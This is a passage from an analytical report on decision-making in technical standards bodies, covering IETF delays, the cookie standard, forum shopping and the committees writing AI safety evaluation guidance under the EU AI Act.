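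Few companies would want to adopt a standard that a committee chose by tossing a coin, so Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving neutral participants the votes to break a deadlock. A government deadline or a very large customer could break one too. A lower voting threshold, such as the two-thirds that ISO requires for a draft standard, also reduces the power to hold out. But it works as it does in the model only if members without a stake in either design cast the deciding votes. If nearly everyone belongs to one camp or the other, a lower threshold just favors the larger camp.

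Groups can also reduce the private benefit that firms are fighting over. If it were 1 instead of 2 in the example, so that *W* was 4, the results of waiting would rise from 57 to 61 and from 71 to 79. Patent rules that limit royalties reduce this benefit, as does writing the standard before firms have products to protect, though early standards can misjudge future needs, as the Internet's original addressing scheme did. More frequent meetings would probably not help much, because the firms are waiting for each other to give up, not for the next meeting.

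The model's most doubtful assumption is that a firm holds out longer only because its proposal is better. A large company can pay delegates for years, while a small one may need the standard to launch its only product. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that the contest may therefore favour large firms' proposals. A company that wants no standard will never concede, so its persistence is not evidence that its design is good.

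### Eight months longer in the IETF

Simcoe's study of the IETF's slowdown between 1993 and 2003 is the best available measurement of the delay such contests cause. It uses a slightly different model, in which firms can make concessions and technology improves while they talk, so some delay is worthwhile. Delay becomes excessive when firms have private reasons to prefer particular designs and lose by making concessions.

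Simcoe used the make-up of each working group's mailing list as a proxy for private interest, which he could not measure directly. For each draft, he calculated the percentage of organisations on the list in the previous year with email addresses ending in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

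Commercial groups might be slower than academic ones because they have harder problems or slower chairs, so Simcoe compared how commercial participation affects the two kinds of document that working groups publish. Standards-track documents carry the IETF's endorsement, so firms have a reason to fight over them. Informational and Experimental documents go through the same process, often in the same group, but without the endorsement. If commercial participation slows standards much more than it slows the other documents, harder problems and slower chairs are unlikely to be the reason.

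The data covered 2,601 drafts that authors had revised at least once. Published standards took 774 days on average from first submission to last revision, and other published documents took 595. Standards took steadily longer as the commercial share of a group rose from 60% to 100%, while the time for other documents barely changed.

| Comparison | Extra days for each percentage point of commercial participation |
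|---|---|
| Standards against other documents | 7.8 |
| The same, using only closely comparable documents | 6.8 |
| The same, within individual working groups | 5.4 |
| Allowing for drafts that switched between the two kinds | 12.3 |
| Standards alone | 4.2 |

Commercial participation grew by about 30 percentage points over the period, so the main estimate of 7.8 days per percentage point implies a delay of nearly eight months for a typical standard. The estimates range from about four months to a year, and the largest is the least precise.

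The effect was strongest for applications and for the protocols that carry their data, where companies were launching new products, and weak or absent for routing and other low-level technology. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer, relative to other documents, than those with only commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that academics have less to trade because they cannot offer a patent licence or support on another committee. The evidence for this delay is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant within individual working groups.

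Simcoe assumes that nobody fights over documents without an endorsement. The dispute over pure ML-KEM is an exception, since the draft is due to become an Informational document and still needed three last calls. If such disputes were common in the 1990s, commercial conflict would have slowed documents both with and without an endorsement, and the true delay would be longer than the estimate. The share of .com addresses is also a rough measure of motive because it could reflect the size of the market, although a larger market should make firms more eager to finish.

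The study measures time, so it does not show who won the arguments or whether the extra months were wasted. An earlier version found that other documents cited the slower standards more often. Delay may have improved them, or important standards may attract both long arguments and many citations.

### Publication times since 2003

The IETF has become slower at publishing documents. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days for documents published in 2001 to 1,170 for those published in 2020. Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, took random samples of 20 documents each from 1998, 2008 and 2018, and found median times of 365, 1,081 and 1,221 days. In the 2018 sample, about 80% of the time passed before the IETF-wide last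 call, mostly in working groups.

Commercial conflict probably explains only part of this. Private-sector participation had passed 80% by 2001. By Simcoe's main estimate, a rise to 100% since then would have added at most 156 days, less than a quarter of the increase that McQuistin and colleagues measured. The effect of each percentage point may have grown, as it did during Simcoe's period. But McQuistin and colleagues also found that newer documents go through more drafts, depend on more earlier documents and place more requirements on implementers. Huitema adds that the IETF had about eight meeting attendees for every document it published in 1998, and about five in 2018, so each draft may get less attention.

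*Behind the drafts* (Ramirez, 2025) examines 6,971 email conversations about individual drafts from 2000 to 2023, each with at least 30 messages. The number of such conversations has fallen, and more of the discussion now comes late in a draft's life. Late objections are harder to resolve because other documents and products may already depend on the text, though Ramirez does not separate objections from other messages.

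Publication times also leave out the most successful delays, those that stop a draft from ever being published. According to Huston's *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (2024), about one in five of the 39,719 drafts submitted since June 1989 became a published document. Most of the others presumably failed for lack of interest, and new drafts may have replaced some of them. But any draft that a rival firm blocked until its author gave up would also be among them, and would not affect the average publication time.

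### Choosing a friendlier body

An author whose proposal is stuck can take it elsewhere. Huitema's sample includes a specification that failed to reach consensus in the TLS working group. Its author resubmitted it to the Independent Stream, which publishes documents without requiring the IETF's approval. It appeared six and a half years after the first draft, as a stable published text without the IETF's endorsement.

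Economists call the choice between standards bodies forum shopping. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), users cannot easily judge a technology, so they rely on a standards body's endorsement. Strict bodies give more convincing endorsements but demand more from the technology's sponsor, such as cheaper patent licences. The sponsor picks the most lenient body whose endorsement will still persuade users, so a company with a doubtful design needs a stricter body than one with an excellent design. When there are few bodies to choose from, a sponsor may have to concede more than it would like.

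*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compared the rules of real bodies with these predictions. Bodies that were friendlier to sponsors required smaller concessions from them, and sponsors with better standards tended to choose these bodies. The second result is not evidence that sponsor-friendly rules produce good standards, because in the model such bodies attract sponsors whose technology would have been good anyway.

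A company's ability to leave also affects how others treat it while it stays. Browser makers could move work on HTML out of the W3C when they set up the WHATWG, because people used their browsers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had no such power over encrypted video when it left the W3C. Leaving works best for members whose products the others need, and those members may only have to threaten it.

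Disagreement between opposing camps can also prevent a group from producing a standard. Farrell and Simcoe mention an IEEE committee on ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, which disbanded after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree. Taking work elsewhere is harder at the IETF because it has few competitors for Internet protocols, and its Steering Group must approve each new working group, partly to stop authors from seeking out a sympathetic one.

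### The cookie standard that browsers ignored

Browser makers can also prevail by staying in the group and not implementing what it decides, as happened with the IETF's cookie standard. A cookie is a small piece of text that a browser stores for a website and sends back later, which lets a shop remember what is in a customer's basket. Netscape built cookies into its browser before any standards body had discussed them. The IETF took up the work in December 1995 and published a standard, RFC 2109, in February 1997.

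While writing RFC 2109, the IETF's cookie standard, participants noticed a privacy problem. A web page can load an image from another company's server, and that server can set a cookie. An advertising company with images on thousands of sites can therefore recognise the same browser on all of them. The standard required browsers to refuse these "third-party" cookies unless the user chose to allow them. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* credits the IETF's public process with spotting the flaw quickly.

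Netscape and Microsoft, which made the dominant browsers, went on accepting third-party cookies by default. Lou Montulli, who invented cookies and co-wrote the standard, worked at Netscape, but IETF participants speak for themselves, so his support did not commit the company. Advertising companies opposed the restriction, and the only browser to apply it would have risked breaking websites for a protection few users would notice.

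The browser makers also had a technical excuse, because some browsers already in use misread cookies in the format that RFC 2109 specified. The working group spent more than three years on a replacement, which the IETF published in October 2000 as RFC 2965. It used a new message format but kept the restriction on third-party cookies, and the main browsers ignored it too. In 2011 the IETF replaced it with RFC 6265, which describes how browsers actually handle cookies and lets them decide how to treat third-party cookies.

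The working group accepted the proposal from the restriction's supporters, and it remained in the published standard for 14 years. The browser makers prevailed in practice, without filing an appeal or delaying the text. Researchers usually measure influence by contributions, votes or surviving wording, so they would mistakenly count the restriction's supporters as the winners.

Each browser maker's refusal affected only its own users, however, because a browser can reject third-party cookies without anyone else's cooperation. Apple's Safari later blocked them by default. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase them out, but dropped the plan in 2024. A refusal does more damage when a protocol needs support at both ends of a connection. A company with few users lacks comparable power, because ignoring a standard mainly makes its own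 product less compatible.

### What running code does to equality

The IETF has always considered implementation part of a good decision, as its slogan "rough consensus and running code" shows. For many years a specification needed at least two independent implementations that worked together before it could move beyond the first level of the standards track. The IETF has since merged the upper levels. Implementing a specification still reveals faults that careful readers miss. Huitema notes that deployment tests of TLS 1.3 uncovered problems when the specification was almost finished.

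The need for code also gives some participants more power than others. In a working group, a privacy researcher's sound objection counts as much as a browser engineer's, but the engineer's employer decides whether the published standard has any effect. Everyone in the group knows this, so "we will not ship that" influences the discussion even without a technical argument. Under Resnick's principles, the remark should not count as an answer to an objection, but a group that disregards it risks publishing a standard that browsers ignore, as happened with the cookie standard.

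Participants also contribute unequally to the writing. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. They also report criticism that the IETF's confrontational working style keeps out non-profit organisations, which are the most likely to argue for rules that implementers do not want.

Implementers also ignore standards for reasons other than commercial interest. McQuistin and colleagues studied 251 documents that other researchers had labelled by success, and found that those with clear requirements that built on existing work were more likely to succeed. Authors can therefore make adoption more likely by writing better specifications. But building on existing work also suits companies whose products are already on the market, and the restriction on third-party cookies would have required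 those companies to change a default their customers relied on.

The WHATWG handles the problem by asking for support from two implementers before it adds a feature to the text. Under that rule, the cookie restriction would probably have failed at the proposal stage in 1997, which could have saved the working group years of effort. But there would then have been no published standard to compare the browsers' behavior against.

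## How the bodies writing AI safety evaluation guidance decide

Browser makers could ignore the IETF's cookie standard because no law required them to follow it. Some of the AI standards that committees are now writing will be harder to ignore, because under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the law. Most other safety evaluation guidance (documents, benchmarks or standards that set out how to test an AI system's safety and report the result) is voluntary.

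The table covers five bodies that write AI safety evaluation guidance. Not all of them work like a standards consortium, and in some, contributors have no vote.

| Body | Who takes part | Who makes the final decision | Work related to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Companies, academics, individuals and other organisations | Members and working groups, preferably by consensus | AILuminate, a benchmark that grades chatbots |
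| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | The national bodies, by vote | Standards on managing and testing AI |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts from European national standards bodies, plus groups representing consumers, workers and others | The national bodies, by vote; the European Commission then decides whether the text gets legal effect | Standards supporting the AI Act |
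| CAISI | US government staff and a consortium of outside organisations | The agency | Guidance on misuse and tests of particular models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop the most advanced AI models | The member companies | Reports on testing for dangerous capabilities |

### Paying and voting in MLCommons

MLCommons grew out of meetings in 2018 between people from Baidu, Google and three American universities. Those meetings led to MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train AI models. According to its published history, MLCommons launched as an organisation in December 2020 and started its working group on AI Risk and Reliability in November 2023. That group develops AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers.

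Members pay according to their size and type. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists these terms, alongside a notice that fees would rise from June 2025, so a company that joins now may pay more:

| Member | Joining fee | Yearly fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| University academic | None | None | Yes, after six months as an individual member |
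| Non-profit or public body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or public body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Individual, or organisation with fewer than 10 employees | None | None | None listed |

A consumer charity with 20 employees would pay as much as a software company of the same size, but only the company could vote. Academics get a vote for free, which gives people outside industry some say. Government agencies and campaign groups, which may want stricter tests than the companies do, have to rely on persuasion.

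People without a vote can still join the AI Risk and Reliability working group, which has no access requirement. The groups that write MLPerf's main speed tests admit only members and affiliates. Affiliates join for free and can follow the work as "silent participants". The membership terms grant voting rights but do not list the decisions that members vote on, so lacking a vote may matter little in the AI Risk and Reliability group and more in the organisation's wider affairs.

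MLCommons prefers not to vote, and its principles include "Favor grudging consensus over 51/49 votes, especially for big decisions". As with rough consensus in the IETF, members need only be able to live with a decision. But unlike Resnick's guide, the MLCommons principle does not require a group to answer an objection once the objector has stopped arguing, so a firm that gave in because it was tired would look the same as one that found the answer good enough.

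Many of the people who worked on AILuminate have employers with an interest in the results. At the launch of version 1.0, a speaker from Meta, which develops language models, presented the assessment standard, the rules for judging an answer. A speaker from NVIDIA, which sells the chips used to run such models, presented the automatic evaluator that applies those rules. MLCommons' *AILuminate v1.0 benchmark supporting resources* also lists speakers from two small firms, Veritech and Reins AI, and from the UL Research Institutes, a non-profit safety research organisation. Who presented each part is only a rough guide to who decided what went into it.

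Some participants in the working group also worked with UL researchers on a separate project that rates how reliable benchmarks are. The project is a useful check, but it is not fully independent because people involved in AILuminate helped design it.

### How AILuminate grades a model

Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. The evaluator marks each answer as acceptable or a violation of the assessment standard. MLCommons then compares the chatbot's share of violations with that of a reference system, which it built from small models that anyone can download.

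| Grade | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's share |

Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others scale with the percentage of prompts to which the reference system gives unsafe answers. In a hypothetical case where the reference fails on 4% of prompts, "good" runs from 2% to 6%, so a chatbot that fails on 5% is "good". If MLCommons replaced the reference with one that fails on 2%, "good" would run from 1% to 3%, and the same chatbot would be only "fair".

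The choice of reference system may therefore affect a company's grade as much as any decision about the prompts. A company whose model sits near a grade boundary would gain from a weaker reference, and it could argue for one on technical grounds, for example that the stronger candidate refuses too many harmless requests. Grading against a reference spares the members from having to agree on what share of unsafe answers is acceptable, which they might never have done. But a buyer who sees "good" learns that the model is about as safe as some freely available ones, which may not be safe enough for the buyer's purpose.

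### From a benchmark to an international standard

MLCommons also takes its methods to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on artificial intelligence. MLCommons reports that two SC 42 standards on testing AI systems now cite its benchmarks as examples. It is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmark quality and red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. MLCommons has experience that few others can offer, but it will also benefit if the finished criteria resemble its existing methods.

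In SC 42, each country votes through its national standards body. Under ISO and IEC's rules, a draft international standard needs two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against a draft submitted without technical reasons. If only 30 participating members vote and 22 are in favour, the draft passes the two-thirds test with 73% but fails because the eight votes against are more than a quarter. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore effectively needs 75% in favour, slightly more than the 71% needed in 3GPP.

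The people who run the drafting have much of the influence. *Bias baked in*, a 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, found that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups as convenors, who judge when a group has reached consensus. The report also found named editors for seven ISO/IEC standards on the work programme of JTC 21, the European committee. Company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM, edited six of them.

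One anonymous expert who sits on both committees told the Observatory that industry lobbying often kept SC 42's texts to recommendations, since binding requirements cost companies money. Another, more ordinary explanation is that SC 42, as an international committee, writes for many countries with no AI law, and recommendations may be all its members can agree on.

SC 42 has published more than twice as many standards as its European counterpart, JTC 21. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development in July, compared with 18 and 35 for JTC 21.

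### How a European AI standard gets approved

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as Switzerland and Türkiye. In June 2021 they set up JTC 21 to work on AI, and in 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked them for the standards that the AI Act would need. A standard goes through these steps:

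1. Experts in one of JTC 21's five working groups write a draft. National bodies appoint most of the experts, but at this level they speak for themselves or their employers.
2. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry on the draft. The national bodies vote and send comments, and anyone in a member country can comment through its national body.
3. If necessary, the working group revises the draft, and the national bodies take a formal vote on it.
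4. The Commission checks the adopted standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard can then presume that they comply with the requirements it covers.

Even after the last step, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The enquiry on the first of these standards ran for 12 weeks. Seventeen partner organisations could comment on the draft but not vote, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC weight national votes by country size, so Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's.

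Each national body settles its position in a "mirror committee" of local members. A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees, while a small German firm will normally join only the German one. One expert told the Observatory about meetings where people from seven countries raised their hands and expressed similar views, and said "they all have the same line manager". 3GPP caps the votes of a corporate group, but a cap on companies would be hard to apply where countries cast the votes.

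At the time of the Observatory's report, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must follow the position its national body has agreed on.

Four organisations have special rights because EU law reserves a place for their interests: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for trade unions and Small Business Standards for small firms. People in the standards world call them "Annex III organisations", after the part of the EU regulation that lists them. According to a presentation by CEN and CENELEC (2026), they can send experts to any working group with the same rights as other experts, but they are only observers in the main committee. Only they can file a formal opinion on a draft, which every national body can see during the ballot and which appears again alongside the result.

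### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. It found 143 people:

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
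| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four representatives, while most European companies had only one. The Observatory grouped consultants with companies because consultants do not have to name their clients publicly. This is reasonable for large consultancies that work for technology companies, but some consultants may have represented only themselves.

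In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that more than 200 experts had registered, so the Observatory had missed at least 57. The Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants looking for clients presumably have more reason to mention it than civil servants do. If there were 200 experts, industry's share would have been between 39%, if none of the missing 57 came from companies or consultancies, and 68%, if all of them did.

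A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, the Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two accounts may differ because the committee's membership changed, or because people whom the Observatory counted as consultants described themselves as independent. The Commission's reply does not include the breakdown or the number of respondents, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

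Neither count measures influence. An officer of one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people there followed the work and at most five wrote anything. Civil society groups hold some important posts in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, an ETUC representative has always chaired the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

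The EU pays for much of this participation. According to the Commission, it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS and €366,000 to ETUC for standards work on all subjects, not just AI. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. The money helps these organisations keep taking part, but ETUC's grant has to cover every field that affects workers, from machinery to software.

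For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about how they worked. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts often struggled to find the time and money for the work. Technical specialists were unsure how to handle the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights, which product safety standards had not covered before.

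Gornet argues that standards bodies respond to hard questions of value by keeping their standards general. If a committee cannot agree on how much bias a recruitment tool may show, it can require the company to set a limit and document it. Every member can accept that text, but the company is left to decide how much bias is acceptable. Gornet expected the committee's main standard on trustworthy AI to repeat much of the law it was supposed to make precise, and proposed writing standards for particular uses instead, so that a committee could state specific requirements.

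### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented disagreement in JTC 21 was about quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to have procedures for designing, testing and monitoring them. SC 42 had published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. According to the expert who sat on both committees, American and large technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it. A company that had adopted 42001 could then have relied on the same procedures in Europe and elsewhere. The Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

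Opponents had two main objections. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The two texts also use "risk" differently. Under 42001, an organisation looks at risks to itself, which it may weigh against opportunities, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a company looking at its own risks might accept a small chance of a lawsuit in return for lower costs, but under the Act the harm to the applicants counts whether or not anyone sues.

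JTC 21 settled the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 by starting its own standard and comparing it with 42001 line by line. It kept what fitted the EU AI Act and departed from 42001 elsewhere. The Observatory reports that the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The Commission assessed 42001 separately and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, mainly for the reasons the opponents had given.

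The new text went to public enquiry in October 2025 as a draft of EN 18286. One annex matches the draft's clauses to those of 42001, and another covers consulting people whose rights a system may affect. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' commercial catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July.

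The supporters of 42001 still got part of what they wanted, because in November 2025 JTC 21 also put 42001 itself to enquiry for direct adoption as a European standard. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that 42001 does not meet all of the Act's requirements on quality management, so EN 18286 is the standard meant to give companies legal cover. Companies that want both certificates face two overlapping sets of paperwork.

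The opponents may have won the central point more because of the Commission than because of their numbers or arguments. A quality management standard that the Commission refuses to cite gives companies no legal protection, so members who preferred 42001 had little to gain by holding out once the Commission made its view known. But this account depends on the chair, one anonymous expert and the Commission's letters. The minutes, which are not public, might show that the group decided for other reasons.

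### Missed deadlines and a fast track

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, a new request in the second quarter of that year moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect. Companies would have had no time to apply the standards before they had to comply.

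In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC approved "an exceptional package of measures" (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. The working group would deal with any comments in the next version.

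The law firm CMS reported that some of the drafters thought the plan would probably do serious harm to standardisation, while supporters said it balanced urgency with openness because the public enquiry remained. The critics have a point about the enquiry comments, because under the normal procedure a consumer group that finds an error can press for a correction before publication. On the fast track, the standard could come into legal use with the error still in it, and companies would have built their procedures around it by the time a new version appeared. Waiting also causes problems, because companies without a standard have to interpret the law on their own.

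The measures did not bring the standards in by the boards' target of the end of 2026. At a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, JTC 21 expected a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to enquiry on 23 January 2026. It later split these subjects into separate parts. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the part on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation, went to enquiry on 28 May and is forecast for publication in May 2027. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry three weeks earlier and is forecast for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

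EN 18286, the committee's first standard, also seems to have gone through a formal vote instead of the shortcut. In July 2026 the drafts on risk management, bias, data quality and the evaluation of computer vision systems were still in development. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so the committee had not yet finished a standard under the AI Act for measuring whether a system is safe.

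The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these rules should wait until standards and other support were ready. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the final regulation set fixed dates instead. The rules for uses the Act lists as high-risk now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the remaining high-risk rules apply from August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

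Companies that wanted more time before the rules applied got it, whatever caused the delay. Some people the Observatory interviewed suspected that large technology companies were deliberately slowing the work because they preferred the international standards. The Commission's representatives in Copenhagen mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The workload was also heavy, with the risk management draft alone drawing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments. Those requests could have come from conscientious experts or from people trying to delay the work, and the total doesn't show how many came from each.

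The Commission also caused some of the extra work. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure and level of detail. The Commission later sent back the cybersecurity draft with a list of improvements, which led to a thorough rewrite. It has since promised to assess every draft it requested before the draft goes to public enquiry. This takes time early on but should prevent the worst outcome, in which the national bodies adopt a standard that the Commission then refuses to cite.

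If the standards are inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under the AI Act. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. In October it proposed a reform of European standardisation that would clarify when it may use them and set firmer deadlines. The reform aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to the Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission could credibly replace a delayed standard with its own specifications, members that hoped to gain from a stalled committee would have less bargaining power.

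### Closed minutes and the Ombudsman's inquiry

JTC 21 shares its agendas, minutes and lists of participants only with its members. Its code of conduct forbids them to reveal who took part, or on whose behalf, when they use information from outside the official minutes. The members' platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer.

An outsider cannot find out which company proposed a clause in a JTC 21 standard, who opposed it, or why a convenor decided that the group had reached consensus. Researchers therefore could not study JTC 21's accepted proposals as they have studied those of 3GPP, whose files are public.

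Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It argued that standards which form part of EU law should follow openness rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the process. She found this hard to reconcile with a court ruling that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies in detail.

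The Commission replied that it monitored the work closely. It had seven officials registered as observers, who advised on the law but did not draft the standards. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the court ruling that gives the public access to finished standards does not extend to minutes. It added that publishing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also objected to applying the rules for expert groups, because they require experts to have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude the companies that build AI systems.

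That last argument is sound against a ban on conflicts of interest, but the Observatory had also asked for the milder step of publishing experts' affiliations and consultants' clients. A Microsoft engineer could still write a standard if the public knew who employed them. The IETF and 3GPP make far more of their records public. The Commission's better argument is that anyone can join through a national body and read the documents, although one expert from a non-profit told the Observatory that getting access took nine months.

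By April 2026, Anjinho thought the Commission's oversight had become much clearer but the question of openness had not. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public has a right to see agendas, minutes and participant lists, and asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to require more openness.

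The European Ombudsman closed the Observatory's case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and reviews their texts properly before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press for more open procedures and suggested ways to do so. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC, which would have to open their files, were not the subject of the inquiry.

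### CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum

In the United States, NIST, the government standards agency that also selected ML-KEM, writes some of the guidance itself through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In February 2024 the institute set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise.

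NIST staff decide what to publish without a vote by the consortium's members. They write a draft, invite public comments and revise it as they see fit, as they did with two successive drafts on how developers should manage the risk of people misusing powerful models. No company can hold up a document by refusing to agree, as it could in a consensus body, but a dissatisfied member also has no equivalent of a formal objection or an appeal to other members. CAISI also tests models itself, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It answers to the government of the day, which changed its name and priorities that year without needing the consortium's consent.

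The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop the most advanced models can be members, so academics and civil society groups may advise it but cannot take part in its decisions. It publishes reports on subjects such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

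Members of such a small group know one another's methods well and can compare problems they would not discuss in a public working group. They also choose which of their shared practices to call good practice. The Forum publishes its reports but not the discussions behind them, so readers cannot tell whether a recommended test is the strictest the members considered or the strictest they would all accept.

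## What the evidence predicts for AI safety evaluation guidance

Research on the W3C, the IETF and 3GPP suggests five things to expect from the bodies that write AI safety evaluation guidance. The table rates how well the evidence supports each one for those three consortia, without adjusting for how AI differs.

| Prediction | Main evidence from the consortia | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Members who supply drafts, test data and staff time shape the text more than their votes suggest | Nine firms sent 60% of 3GPP's contributions, and formal votes on technical questions are rare | Moderate |
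| Contested pass marks become relative grades, options or process requirements | Single cases, such as the two 5G codes and the optional 6G channel width | Fairly weak |
| Agreement slows as commercial or legal stakes rise | Simcoe's comparison of IETF standards with documents that carried no endorsement | Fairly strong for commercial stakes, untested for legal ones |
| Developers who dislike a result move to another body or do not adopt it | Single cases, such as cookies and HTML, and economic models | Moderate |
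| Chairs and editors matter most where minutes are closed | Disputes that outsiders could follow because the records were public | Weak |

### Drafts, test data and staff time

The member that writes the first draft chooses the scope, definitions and method that others then have to criticise. Anyone who objects usually has to write replacement text, which takes staff time. Safety tests also need prompts and human ratings of a model's answers, which are expensive to produce. A group with only one usable set of prompts and ratings will probably build its test around that set.

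A European Commission policymaker interviewed for Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) thought that substance and knowledge won arguments in standards committees, and that political pressure did not. Large companies can pay for more expertise. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* reports that Big Tech staff attend for up to 80 hours a week, which makes sense only as a team's total, while many civil society groups and small firms lack the money and time to take part. Most of the experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought that civil society faced prohibitive barriers in JTC 21, the European AI committee.

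In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, however, the Commission's ruling mattered more than having a finished text or holding the editor's post. Drafting a standard seems to give less power when somebody outside the committee can reject it.

A change in EU law offers a way to test the prediction. Since 2022, only national standards bodies may take decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission had complained that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all stakeholders. If votes were the main source of influence, the standards ETSI writes on request should since have moved away from those companies' positions. If the same engineers still write the drafts and the texts have barely changed, that would be consistent with the prediction.

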